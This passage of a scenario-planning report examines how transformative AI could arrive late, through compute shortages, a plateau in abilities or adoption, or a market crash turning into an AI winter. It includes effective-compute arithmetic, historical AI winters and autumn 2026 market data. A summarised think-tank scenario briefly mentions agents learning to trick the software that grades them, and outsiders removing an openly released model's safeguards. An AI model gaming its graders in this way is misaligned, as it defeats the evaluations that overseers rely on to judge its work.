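Suppose transformative AI needs *M* times today's effective compute, and that each year compute grows by a factor *c* and algorithmic efficiency by a factor *a*. The wait in years is then ln *M* ÷ ln(*c* × *a*).

The running example assumes that *M* is one million, though nobody knows the true figure. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the wait is 5.1 years. The slow case uses 1.4-fold for compute, roughly what better and cheaper chips might provide if spending stayed flat, and 1.5-fold for algorithms, close to Gundlach's low estimate. Effective compute then grows 2.1-fold a year and the wait is 18.6 years, from the start of 2027 to mid-2045.

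The table gives arrival years for three values of *M*, all of them illustrative:

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in algorithms | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2029 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2030 | 2033 | 2037 |
| 1.4 | 3 | 2031 | 2036 | 2041 |
| 1.4 | 1.5 | 2036 | 2045 | 2054 |

Projecting the fast rates backwards gives today's leading systems about a million times the effective compute of those of late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The millionfold assumption therefore places transformative AI about as far beyond today's systems as they are beyond the systems of late 2021. For someone who thinks AI is nearly there, a thousandfold is the better assumption, and then even the slow case ends in 2036. The formula also assumes that enough effective compute will eventually produce transformative AI. If AI lacks some idea that compute can't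 replace, the formula doesn't apply, and progress would plateau.

Even the slow millionfold case ends a few months before the 2045 cutoff, although it would end in 2046 if compute grew 1.35-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold. The slow case is also too pessimistic about the next few years, because developers have already ordered chips and started building sites. If compute instead grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year until the end of 2029, then both dropped to the slow rates, effective compute would rise about 420-fold by 2030. The remaining growth would take ten and a half years, to mid-2040. For growth on that path to take until the end of 2045, the requirement would have to be about 60-millionfold.

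In this example, a shortage that starts around 2030 therefore delays transformative AI by about eight years. That makes it late if it was otherwise due in the late 2030s, but not if it was due in 2032, unless something else adds to the delay.

### Whether AI research could replace the missing compute

The main objection to this estimate is that AI could do AI research. If AI systems found better algorithms quickly enough, developers would need fewer new chips. Even without an explosive acceleration, the millionfold case would move from 2045 to 2036 if algorithms kept improving threefold a year while compute grew only 1.4-fold.

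AI companies report a steep rise in their use of AI for research. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff estimated that the Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. In a comparison of research decisions, that model beat human researchers 64% of the time, against 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI that writes code had grown 100-fold in six months.

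Most of these figures measure activity or opinion, and the companies that published them sell the models. Outside evidence points the same way but is weaker. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* examined contributions to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and found that the share of working days on which contributors merged code representing very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

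Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether such gains are large enough for progress to speed up without more people or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort, which they put at 1, because both have grown about threefold a year;
- how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests;
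- how much that index responds to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, which requires each index point to add at least 15% to research effort. To estimate the actual effect, they spread Anthropic's fourfold figure over the 16 points that Claude models gained after February 2025. The result is about 9% a point, below the required 15%. At 15% a point, those 16 points would have made researchers about nine times as productive.

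The fourfold figure is very probably too high, and it covers only human tasks, which are just part of what research needs. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the effect has been growing. The conclusion also depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, which is disputed. If they improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, instead of threefold, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would push the threshold back up. It is therefore probably too early to tell whether the effect exceeds the threshold.

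Fast AI progress today doesn't settle the question either. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress can be rapid without being self-reinforcing, and it can become self-reinforcing before it visibly accelerates.

Even if AI does speed up AI research, it might run into the same shortages. AI systems doing research need chips to run on and more chips for experiments, and both uses compete with paying customers. Gains can also stall when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost only halves, and further progress on that step saves little more. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might become very good at easily checked work, such as improving code, without much effect on the wider economy, an outcome this report would not count as transformative.

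AI research will probably shorten a shortage but not eliminate it. A planner who is convinced by the case for acceleration should move toward the 2036 date in the example, while one who thinks compute controls the pace should stay nearer 2040 or 2045.

### What this world would look like

If growth slowed around 2030 and stayed slow until 2045, donors and governments would probably have more money than now, because AI would still be useful and improving. Much of the profit would go to owners of scarce assets such as memory factories, power stations and approved sites, while companies that buy compute would do less well. National Law Review already notes that existing data centres may command higher rents as new ones become harder to build.

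AI abilities that were new in 2030 would be cheap by 2045, even if prices fell more slowly than in recent years, so a rural clinic could probably afford a good AI medical assistant. The newest systems, especially those that work alone for days, would be expensive, and suppliers might ration them. Poor countries would get the benefits of AI years after rich ones.

Great powers would compete for factories, memory and electricity. China starts behind in chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. Export controls would stay useful to the United States while chips were scarce, and China would have a strong reason to build its own chip industry. An agreement on AI rules would be harder to reach if each side suspected the other of using it to keep a lead.

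Some dangers would grow more slowly. Fast progress in algorithms lets small groups train models that only the richest companies could train a few years earlier, including models that could help make biological weapons. A group with a thousandth of the compute it needs would wait about six years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and 17 years if they became 1.5 times as efficient. Ordinary pandemics and wars would remain about as likely, so the foundation's food and health projects would keep most of their value.

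Public trust in warnings about AI would probably fall, though less than after a collapse. Forecasters who had expected transformative AI around 2030 would have been wrong, but everyone could see why, and AI would still be improving. Voters might care more about electricity bills, water and noise than about AI systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. The foundation's AI governance graduates might find their first jobs in state energy offices and on planning boards.

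## Picturing a world where AI spreads widely but stops short of transforming it

AI could plateau even if developers get all the data, chips and electricity they want. It might stop improving because nobody knows how to give it the abilities it lacks. Or it might keep improving while firms, hospitals and governments take decades to make use of those improvements.

### Why AI's abilities could stall

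Today's models learn very little on the job. A new employee who mishandles orders in her first week has usually stopped by her third month, and by then she also knows which clients prefer a phone call. A model can keep notes and reread them, but using it does not normally change the model. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called this a huge obstacle to getting ordinary office work out of AI. Companies could train a model on their own records, but those records leave out much of what their staff know.

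Small errors also add up over long tasks. If an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% a step, it will succeed 90% of the time. Agents do better than this when they can notice and repair their mistakes, which is easier in programming than in a negotiation.

In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $917. Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code or the logs. They still saw the result as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Unreliability is therefore becoming a weaker reason to expect a stall, at least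 in software.

Poor returns to reinforcement learning could also cause a stall. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) uses OpenAI's charts to compare reinforcement learning with inference, the computing a model does when it answers a question. Letting a model think longer, with 100 times as much inference, raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

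Ord then estimated how much more compute a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take. Each such jump took about 100 times as much compute in the first, text-based stage of training. Other researchers estimate that matching it with inference takes a thousandfold increase. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so it would take a millionfold increase.

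Scaling up reinforcement learning seemed to take little compute at first because developers started with so little of it. When it used 1% as much compute as the first stage of training, a tenfold increase added only about 9% to the total. By July 2025, xAI was using about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the first stage. From there, another tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by 5.5.

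These estimates rely on a few charts, mostly from one company, and models kept improving quickly in the year after Ord published them. Better practice tasks may explain some of that improvement, and developers have strong reasons to look for more efficient methods. His argument is better evidence that one method will become expensive than that progress will stop.

If AI does need a new idea, the wait could be long. The 1967 technology forecasts by Kahn and Wiener imply that a missing technology has about a 1.8% chance of arriving each year, or 4.8% for computing. If AI stalled at the start of 2030, the chance of it still being stalled at the end of 2045 would be 75% at the lower rate and 46% at the higher. These figures are illustrative, and the amount of money and talent now going into AI is a reason to expect the higher rate or something above it.

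### Why firms take so long to change

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the slow spread of electric power to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. He noted in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, almost twenty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Their share took roughly another twenty years to reach half.

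At first, factory owners used a large electric motor to turn the same overhead shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, which saved little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, but this required new buildings, jobs and training, and owners were reluctant to scrap factories that still worked.

Investment of this kind also distorts productivity figures, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). If a firm with 100 workers assigns five of them to redesigning its work around AI, its sales fall, and so does its measured productivity, because statisticians do not count a redesigned process as output. When the redesign raises sales years later, the figures overstate the improvement because they left out the work that produced it. The paper estimates that counting the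 hidden investment that went with computers and software would raise US productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official level. A planner who sees flat productivity in 2035 therefore can't tell from that alone whether AI has reached a plateau or firms are still reorganising.

Patel instead thinks the main reason large companies haven't rebuilt their work around AI is that AI can't yet do the work. If he is right, an AI that could learn on the job would spread much faster than electric motors did.

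### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the best-known case for a slow transformation. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal, but over decades and under human control. A new AI method has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. They argue that each of these stages can only happen so fast.

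Their evidence includes about fifty kinds of software that predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most use decades-old statistical techniques, partly because institutions can't easily test complicated models for safety. Epic, a medical records company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That helped in tests on past records, but hospitals needed the warning before any doctor had acted.

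Fear of accidents also limits how quickly AI can learn from experience. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars similarly improved through practice and data, but this took more than twenty years because developers could not safely let cars that drove badly practise on public roads.

This world could come about even if AI's abilities keep improving. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor objected in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, to some readers adopting their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities advance rapidly.

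Their main policy is resilience, which means improving society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They prefer this to nonproliferation, which would restrict who can have powerful AI. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that rivals can match the best models within months, so restrictions would delay the spread of powerful AI only briefly. Governments could instead pay people to report software flaws, help schools and power grids find their own weaknesses, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Many of these measures would be useful however AI develops. But resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they concede that the US government has been bad at all of these.

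Some of their proposals would be dangerous if their view of AI were wrong. They favour releasing models openly to keep power from concentrating in a few companies, but accept that this might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

### The main replies

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones today. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The studies probably measured different things, and neither shows that doctors are letting AI make their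 decisions.

Alexander also disputes the speed limits on learning. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a self-driving car that needs twenty years must be learning inefficiently, and he sees no reason why AI should stay that way. Most importantly, he argues that AI companies use AI themselves and face little regulation, so if AI speeds up their research enough, it may overcome the other obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better software can't remove limits outside the software, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. This disagreement mostly affects how likely a plateau is. If AI research did not accelerate in that way, Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the following decades would be the more plausible one.

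The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but not that it will be safe. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argues that AI may quickly become dangerous in fields such as hacking and biology, and that this could justify unusually strict rules. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adapt. Slow adoption therefore protects jobs much better than it protects computer networks.

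Others object to the word "normal". *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like past technologies. A forum post, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to imagine chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI. Systems that could make those decisions well would have something close to general human intelligence, and a world full of them might pass the threshold for transformative AI after all.

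### Adoption and productivity so far

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they used AI in any part of their business in the previous two weeks. The share that had rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that pace, about six points a year, nine in ten firms would use AI by the end of 2037. But the survey counts a firm that drafts a few emails with AI the same as one that has rebuilt its work around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, according to a survey cited by Narayanan and Kapoor. Both figures have probably risen since.

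Programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code was evidently only one of the things holding back releases, since someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Some of the gap may close as companies reorganise, as the J-curve predicts.

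Economists' estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy vary widely. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average savings on each. He assumed that AI could help with about 20% of work in the United States and that firms would find it profitable to use it for 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. Savings of about 14% on those tasks would raise productivity by a total of 0.66% over the decade.

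Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula in *AI and Growth* but drew the inputs from a wider range of published values. Their median estimate is 0.68% a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's. In 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast almost 1.5% a year for ten years once adoption was widespread. All these estimates are from 2024 or earlier, so they don't reflect what newer agents can do.

### Would today's models be enough, given twenty years?

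The hardest case for the idea of a plateau is a world where the models of December 2026 never improve but spread for twenty years. Engineers would still build better products around them, adding ways to store what a model learns about a company and to check its work.

The August 2024 survey implies that AI made workers about 25% more productive during the hours they used it. If people came to use it for half of all working hours, with the same gain, productivity would rise by 12.5%, or about 0.6% a year over the twenty years. US labour productivity has grown by about 1.5% a year since the mid-2000s, so doubling that rate would leave productivity about 35% higher after twenty years than it would otherwise be. To produce that increase, AI would have to make people about 70% more productive during half of all working hours. Programmers might see gains that large, but nurses and builders probably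 would not.

The threshold for transformative AI concerns the pace of science and technology, and productivity is only a rough measure of that pace. Suppose that reading, programming, analysis and writing take up 40% of the time a research project needs, and that AI removes 70% of that. The project then takes 72% as long, so research speeds up about 1.4-fold. Even if AI did all of that work instantly, the speed-up would be less than 1.7-fold. To double the pace, AI would have to remove at least half of a project's total time. It might do so in mathematics, where researchers don't have to wait for experiments, but trials of a new drug would still have to follow patients for months or years.

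These percentages are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the important possibility that AI might choose better experiments, so that researchers would need fewer of them. With frozen models, the world would probably still fall short of the threshold, but not by much, and modest improvements over twenty years could close the gap.

*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes one in which AI progress plateaus. Data runs short, agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and adoption takes years. A fictional company called FrontierAI gambles on an enormous training run in 2027. In one ending the run disappoints, AI share prices collapse, and by 2029 AI is a cheap, familiar tool. In the other it succeeds, a rival openly releases a model almost as good, and outsiders remove that model's safeguards. Hackers then overwhelm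 poorly defended shops and local governments.

The scenario has AI progress stalling by late 2026, which did not happen, and its violent ending begins with a jump in ability instead of a plateau. The think tank concludes that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", since wide use of even current AI can change the nature of work. That is compatible with the calculations above, because many jobs could change without science moving twice as fast.

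### Living on the plateau

AI tools would be cheap and widespread. Letting a model think for longer can improve its answers but makes each use more expensive, so the best answers would be expensive at first. But if a dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before, an answer that needed a hundred times the usual compute would cost about as much in 2044 as an ordinary answer did in 2030.

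AI would make research cheaper in every problem area, but by different amounts. The foundation's food researchers could have AI search the literature for crops that tolerate low sunlight, but would still have to build pilot plants and grow the crops. AI could give health workers training material in their own languages and help them with diagnosis, but clinics would still need staff and refrigerators. AI safety researchers might gain the most, because they could study similar systems for years instead of starting again with each new generation.

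The danger from hackers would probably peak early, when attackers had the new tools and many small organisations had not yet strengthened their defences. A long plateau would give defenders time to catch up, provided someone paid for the work. Making a biological weapon would still require materials, equipment and practical skill, so controls on those would stay useful. The great powers would compete less urgently over AI if their generals stopped expecting it to win wars, although the generals would still want it for cyberattacks.

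After twenty years without an AI takeover, the public would have little trust in warnings about one, and fewer people would pay for research on systems that might never arrive. Fraud, surveillance and lost jobs would still keep AI in politics, and graduates of the foundation's training project would find work auditing AI products or settling who is liable when those products fail.

Jobs would mostly change gradually, with sharper losses in a few occupations. Copywriters and translators had already seen substantial losses by 2025, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect many other people to end up specifying and checking AI's work. If productivity rose by the 12.5% in the earlier calculation, government revenue would rise by about an eighth at unchanged tax rates, or by less if income shifted from wages to lightly taxed profits. Spending on ageing populations would absorb much of that.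 Donors would be somewhat richer on average, but those who owned AI shares might not be, because investors who had bought at prices that assumed a transformation would own companies that sold a useful tool.

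## Judging whether a market crash would become an AI winter

Investors sold AI shares heavily in the autumn of 2026, and some analysts thought a bubble was bursting. People discussing the end of a boom tend to confuse three events. In a share crash, the owners of AI companies lose money. In a spending collapse, companies stop ordering chips and building data centres. In an AI winter, funding for AI research and interest in it collapse and stay low for years.

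A share crash, a fall in AI spending and a loss of confidence in the field can each happen without the others. Share prices can halve while builders finish data centres that are already funded, and governments brought on the first AI winter by cutting research funding when there were hardly any AI companies to invest in. A share crash delays transformative AI only if it cuts spending, and the delay is long only if funders and researchers then give up on the field.

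### The two AI winters

By the mid-1960s the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation, largely in the hope of reading Russian documents. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of seven scientists, judged that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the government cut most of its funding.

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He supported research on factory automation and on the brain but opposed funding a general science of machine intelligence. The council then stopped funding AI research at most universities, and large-scale funding returned only in 1983. In the United States, Congress barred ARPA, the military research agency that paid for most American AI, from funding work without a direct military use. In 1974 the agency, by then called DARPA, cancelled a speech-recognition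 contract worth $3 million a year. It had wanted a system pilots could talk to, but the system it received could understand words only when they were spoken in a particular order.

Many accounts date the first AI winter to 1974–1980, but the historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023) that it never happened. Membership of the main American association for AI specialists nearly tripled, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership measures interest better than it measures funding, and funding cuts clearly hurt a few famous laboratories. But if the number of people working on AI kept growing, the cuts probably delayed the field less than its leaders remembered.

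The second winter followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The computer maker DEC said two such systems saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985 companies were spending over $1 billion a year on AI. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the military's AI programme failed, every start-up closed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI.

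Much of this had happened by the end of the decade. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run the programming language most used in AI, collapsed because ordinary workstations could do the same job. The half-billion-dollar industry disappeared within about a year. Expert systems also needed constant upkeep. DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989, according to Haigh's later column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, and few other companies could afford that.

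The government cut back too. DARPA had started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly out of fear that Japan would overtake the United States in computing. Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004), a review of a history of the programme, puts its total cost at just over $1 billion. DARPA abandoned the programme's self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, cut new AI spending in 1988 and moved the money to high-performance computing.

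Historians disagree about whether this winter ended in 1993, in 2000 or later. Haigh describes a two-decade slump, partly because mentions of AI in books were still falling in 2010. The research held up better than the term "AI", though. Some researchers kept working on neural networks, the basis of today's AI, under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", and AI publications and funding in South Korea rose during the same years.

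Both winters hit a field that depended on very few funders. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA provided most American support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. Today's AI companies have millions of paying customers, but the expert-system companies had customers too. Haigh compares those earlier companies with the makers of relational databases, which reached the market at about the same time and also began with bold, disputed claims. Companies kept buying the databases because they were worth the cost of running them. A crash is much less likely to become a winter if customers keep paying for AI after the excitement fades.

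### Railways and the dot-com bust

British railway shares peaked in 1845 and had lost more than half their value by 1850. Construction spending kept rising until 1847, because companies had already raised money and begun work. Promoters never built about a third of the lines Parliament had approved, but the network still grew from about 2,400 miles to more than 6,000 in five years.

The dot-com bust was similar. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Many of the companies that built the networks failed. Onwurah, who worked for a telecoms company that also went under, recalls in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble* that Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt, while the equipment makers Nortel and Lucent lost about 99% of their share value. The fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground,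 and their new owners could sell capacity cheaply because they had bought them cheaply.

The equipment left after an AI crash would be less useful than old railways or cables, because railways last for a century and cables for decades, while chips age quickly. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, as in the earlier example of slow growth, a dollar spent on chips in 2031 will buy about five times as much compute as in 2026. The buildings and grid connections, which take years to replace, would keep their value longer.

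### What happened in the autumn of 2026

The Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October. According to CNA (2026), selling began soon afterwards and grew much heavier in the second half of November. On 25 November the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, was briefly 20% below its October record. The main index of chip companies had fallen more than 43% from its June high. Bonds due in 2031 from CoreWeave, which borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out, yielded almost 18%.

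The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes the November fall to circular financing (AI companies investing in their own customers), a leadership crisis at Nvidia, and election results that made tighter limits on data centres seem likely. Prices recovered for several days and then fell again. On 4 December the Nasdaq lost 2.37% and closed at 24,186.78, still up about 4% for the year, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

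Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in the middle of this. It raised $81.3 billion, or up to $93.5 billion if the banks handling the sale use their option to buy more, as Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, explains. Its share price then moved a long way in two weeks:

| Date | Price of one Anthropic share |
|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 |
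| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 |
| 1 December, close | $110.76 |
| 4 December | about $120 |

Investors were therefore still backing some AI companies, but they were more worried about OpenAI. Hindustan Times (2026), carrying a Wall Street Journal article, reported that OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), roughly the same as at the end of September and nearly 20% below its internal target. Customers had been unimpressed by its latest model, GPT-6.2.

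Axios reported in late September that the figure was nearly $70 billion. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later said the company ended that month close to $50 billion, so the lower figure is more reliable. The reports may have used different methods. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) points out that a company can annualize the revenue of a quarter, a month or even one day. A few strong days after the September launch of GPT-6 might have produced a much higher number.

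### Borrowing costs and the war with Iran

Shares would probably have come under some pressure anyway. American and Israeli attacks at the end of February 2026 began a war with Iran that disrupted energy markets and raised oil prices, and investors came to expect inflation and higher interest rates. In September, Ma (2026) reported in *Spiking oil prices jolt U.S. bond yields past 5%* that the yield on ten-year US government bonds had passed 5% for the first time since 2023. It was 5.05% on 12 November, according to The Business Times' *US Treasury yields rise after Trump comments raise concerns of Iran escalation*. On 4 December it was 5.02%, and traders saw a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates within days.

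Higher yields make loans more expensive and reduce what investors will pay for distant profits. A profit of $100 due in fourteen years is worth about $58 today at a 4% interest rate and $51 at 5%. A rise of one percentage point, roughly this year's increase, cuts the value of such profits by about an eighth, far less than the fall in chip shares. CoreWeave's bonds yielded about 13 percentage points more than the government's, and most of that gap reflected the risk that the company would not repay. The war made the fall worse, but doubts about AI companies seem to have caused most of it.

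AI borrowing may have raised yields in turn, though in Collection Industry News' *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street’s true fears about U.S. debt*, the economist Robin Brooks blames government debt instead. He argues that if AI borrowing had pushed up long-term yields, investors' expectations of yields far in the future should have dropped when AI shares fell, but they did not. If he is right, an AI crash would not make long-term borrowing cheap again.

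### How a crash could slow research

Companies that rely on new investment would run short of cash first. OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of September and expected to use up $45 billion in 2026, so it could cover nearly three more years of losses that size. But it has promised to buy about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over 2027–2030, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its annualised revenue. OpenAI would have to sell far more, raise far more or buy less than it promised. Forlini reports that it has already cut both the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it sought.

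Smaller orders would hurt suppliers such as Oracle and Nvidia, which count OpenAI among their major customers. Onwurah's former employer made network equipment and often lent customers the money to buy it, which worked until the customers stopped repaying. She notes that Anthropic now buys compute from a company in which Nvidia is a major investor. A supplier that has invested in a customer loses both the sale and the investment if that customer fails. The European Central Bank has warned that such links make AI debt harder to assess, according to The Standard (2026).

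Computing capacity would keep growing for a while after a crash, as the railways did, because large data centers started before it would still be coming online. Companies would probably cut experiments before they cut service to paying customers, which would slow algorithmic progress. Layoffs would scatter teams that know how to run large training jobs, though these experts might return when funding recovered. Students would choose other subjects, and many would stay in them.

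Cheap second-hand chips would offset part of the lost funding. If bankrupt companies sold their chips and the price of compute halved, a laboratory with half its old budget could buy as much compute as before. Universities could run experiments that only large companies can afford now. But the sell-off would happen only once, and the low prices would discourage manufacturers from expanding packaging and memory capacity, which already limits chip supply. When demand recovered, developers might face a shortage.

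By early December 2026 this process had not gone far, because spending had not collapsed even though share prices had fallen a long way. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Dan Ives, a usually optimistic analyst, who still expected large technology companies to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027. However, he now expected growth in that spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. On 1 December Amazon was seeking $13 billion through new convertible notes, and Hut 8 announced a $7.2 billion lease to an unnamed developer of leading AI models.

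### Would research keep going?

The economist Paul Krugman argues that if AI is a bubble, which he does not claim to know, its bursting will almost surely cause a recession, probably a worse one than followed the 1990s technology boom. Even if the recession were short, he expects a painfully slow recovery, with high unemployment for several years, because recoveries from past bubbles have been slow. A weak economy would reduce AI sales and the advertising income that pays for much of Google's and Meta's research.

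How severe this would be depends partly on debt, and the evidence on that conflicts. Onwurah thinks there is far more exposure to debt than in 2001, which makes the danger closer to that of 2008. Brooks says corporate borrowing is far below its level in the early 2000s. They may be counting different debts, since Onwurah refers to private debt in general. She also points out that technology, media and telecoms companies make up nearly half the value of large American companies, up from a fifth in 2008. A fall in their shares would therefore make many more households poorer, even if the banks were safe.

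Krugman's forecast is about the economy, however, and AI research could continue through a long slump. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). That is about $68 billion a year, while Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute. At those rates, Anthropic could pay for its compute out of sales. It also received about $105 billion from the share sale and a private placement.

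Anthropic's planned spending is much larger than its current costs. Its prospectus lists commitments of more than $70 billion for the next twelve months and more than $450 billion by 2030, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). It also shows a net loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026. Much of that loss was probably an accounting charge that used no cash, because data-centre costs, which Business Today gives as the main cause, were too small to explain it. After a crash, Anthropic could continue at its current size but could not grow as planned.

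Governments might replace some of the lost investment. Fear of Japan led governments to spend more on AI in the 1980s, and rivalry with China could have the same effect. But governments made the cuts in both winters, and the US government has less room to spend now. It ran a deficit of $1.99 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year and paid $1.05 trillion in net interest. China could keep funding its own laboratories even if American shares crashed.

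A bad crash would probably stop AI spending from growing for several years without ending research. A full winter would look much more likely if customers began cancelling. OpenAI's flat revenue is a warning, but its rivals seem to be taking some of its business. Forlini cites data suggesting that Google's newest model is gaining market share.

### How long the delay could last

The formula from the shortage example gives a rough estimate of how long a slump would delay transformative AI. Under that example's millionfold requirement, transformative AI arrives in late 2033 if compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. If both drop to the example's slow rates of 1.4-fold and 1.5-fold during a slump, each year of slump brings about 37% of a normal year's progress and delays arrival by about 0.63 years. All these numbers are illustrative.

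| Slump from the start of 2027 | Similar length | Arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | | late 2035 | 2 years |
| 6 years | 1974–80 or 1987–93 | 2037 | 4 years |
| 13 years | 1987–2000 | early 2042 | 8 years |
| 20 years | Haigh's two-decade slump | mid-2045 | 12 years |

The most likely delay from a serious crash is therefore about two to four years, or around eight if the crash led to a long winter. A six-year slump would make AI late only if it had otherwise been due in 2042 or later. Investors might return more cautiously than the table assumes. If compute grew 1.8-fold a year and algorithms improved twofold after a six-year slump, arrival would move from 2037 to 2040, still before the cutoff.

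A crash alone rarely causes a late arrival, because chips and algorithms keep improving during it and a useful technology attracts new investors once it becomes cheap. The longest AI winter lasted so long partly because expert systems could not learn, and more money would not have fixed that quickly. If a crash delayed transformative AI past 2045, it would probably be because investors had left after discovering that progress had plateaued, or because a war or a pause in AI development had kept them away.

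### The world after a crash

In a late world that began with a crash, governments would have less money than in a slow-growth world, at least until the mid-2030s. They would collect less tax and pay more in unemployment benefits, and foreign aid is easy to cut. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares would lose money at the same time. The foundation's health project might be the only funder left for some of its clinics.

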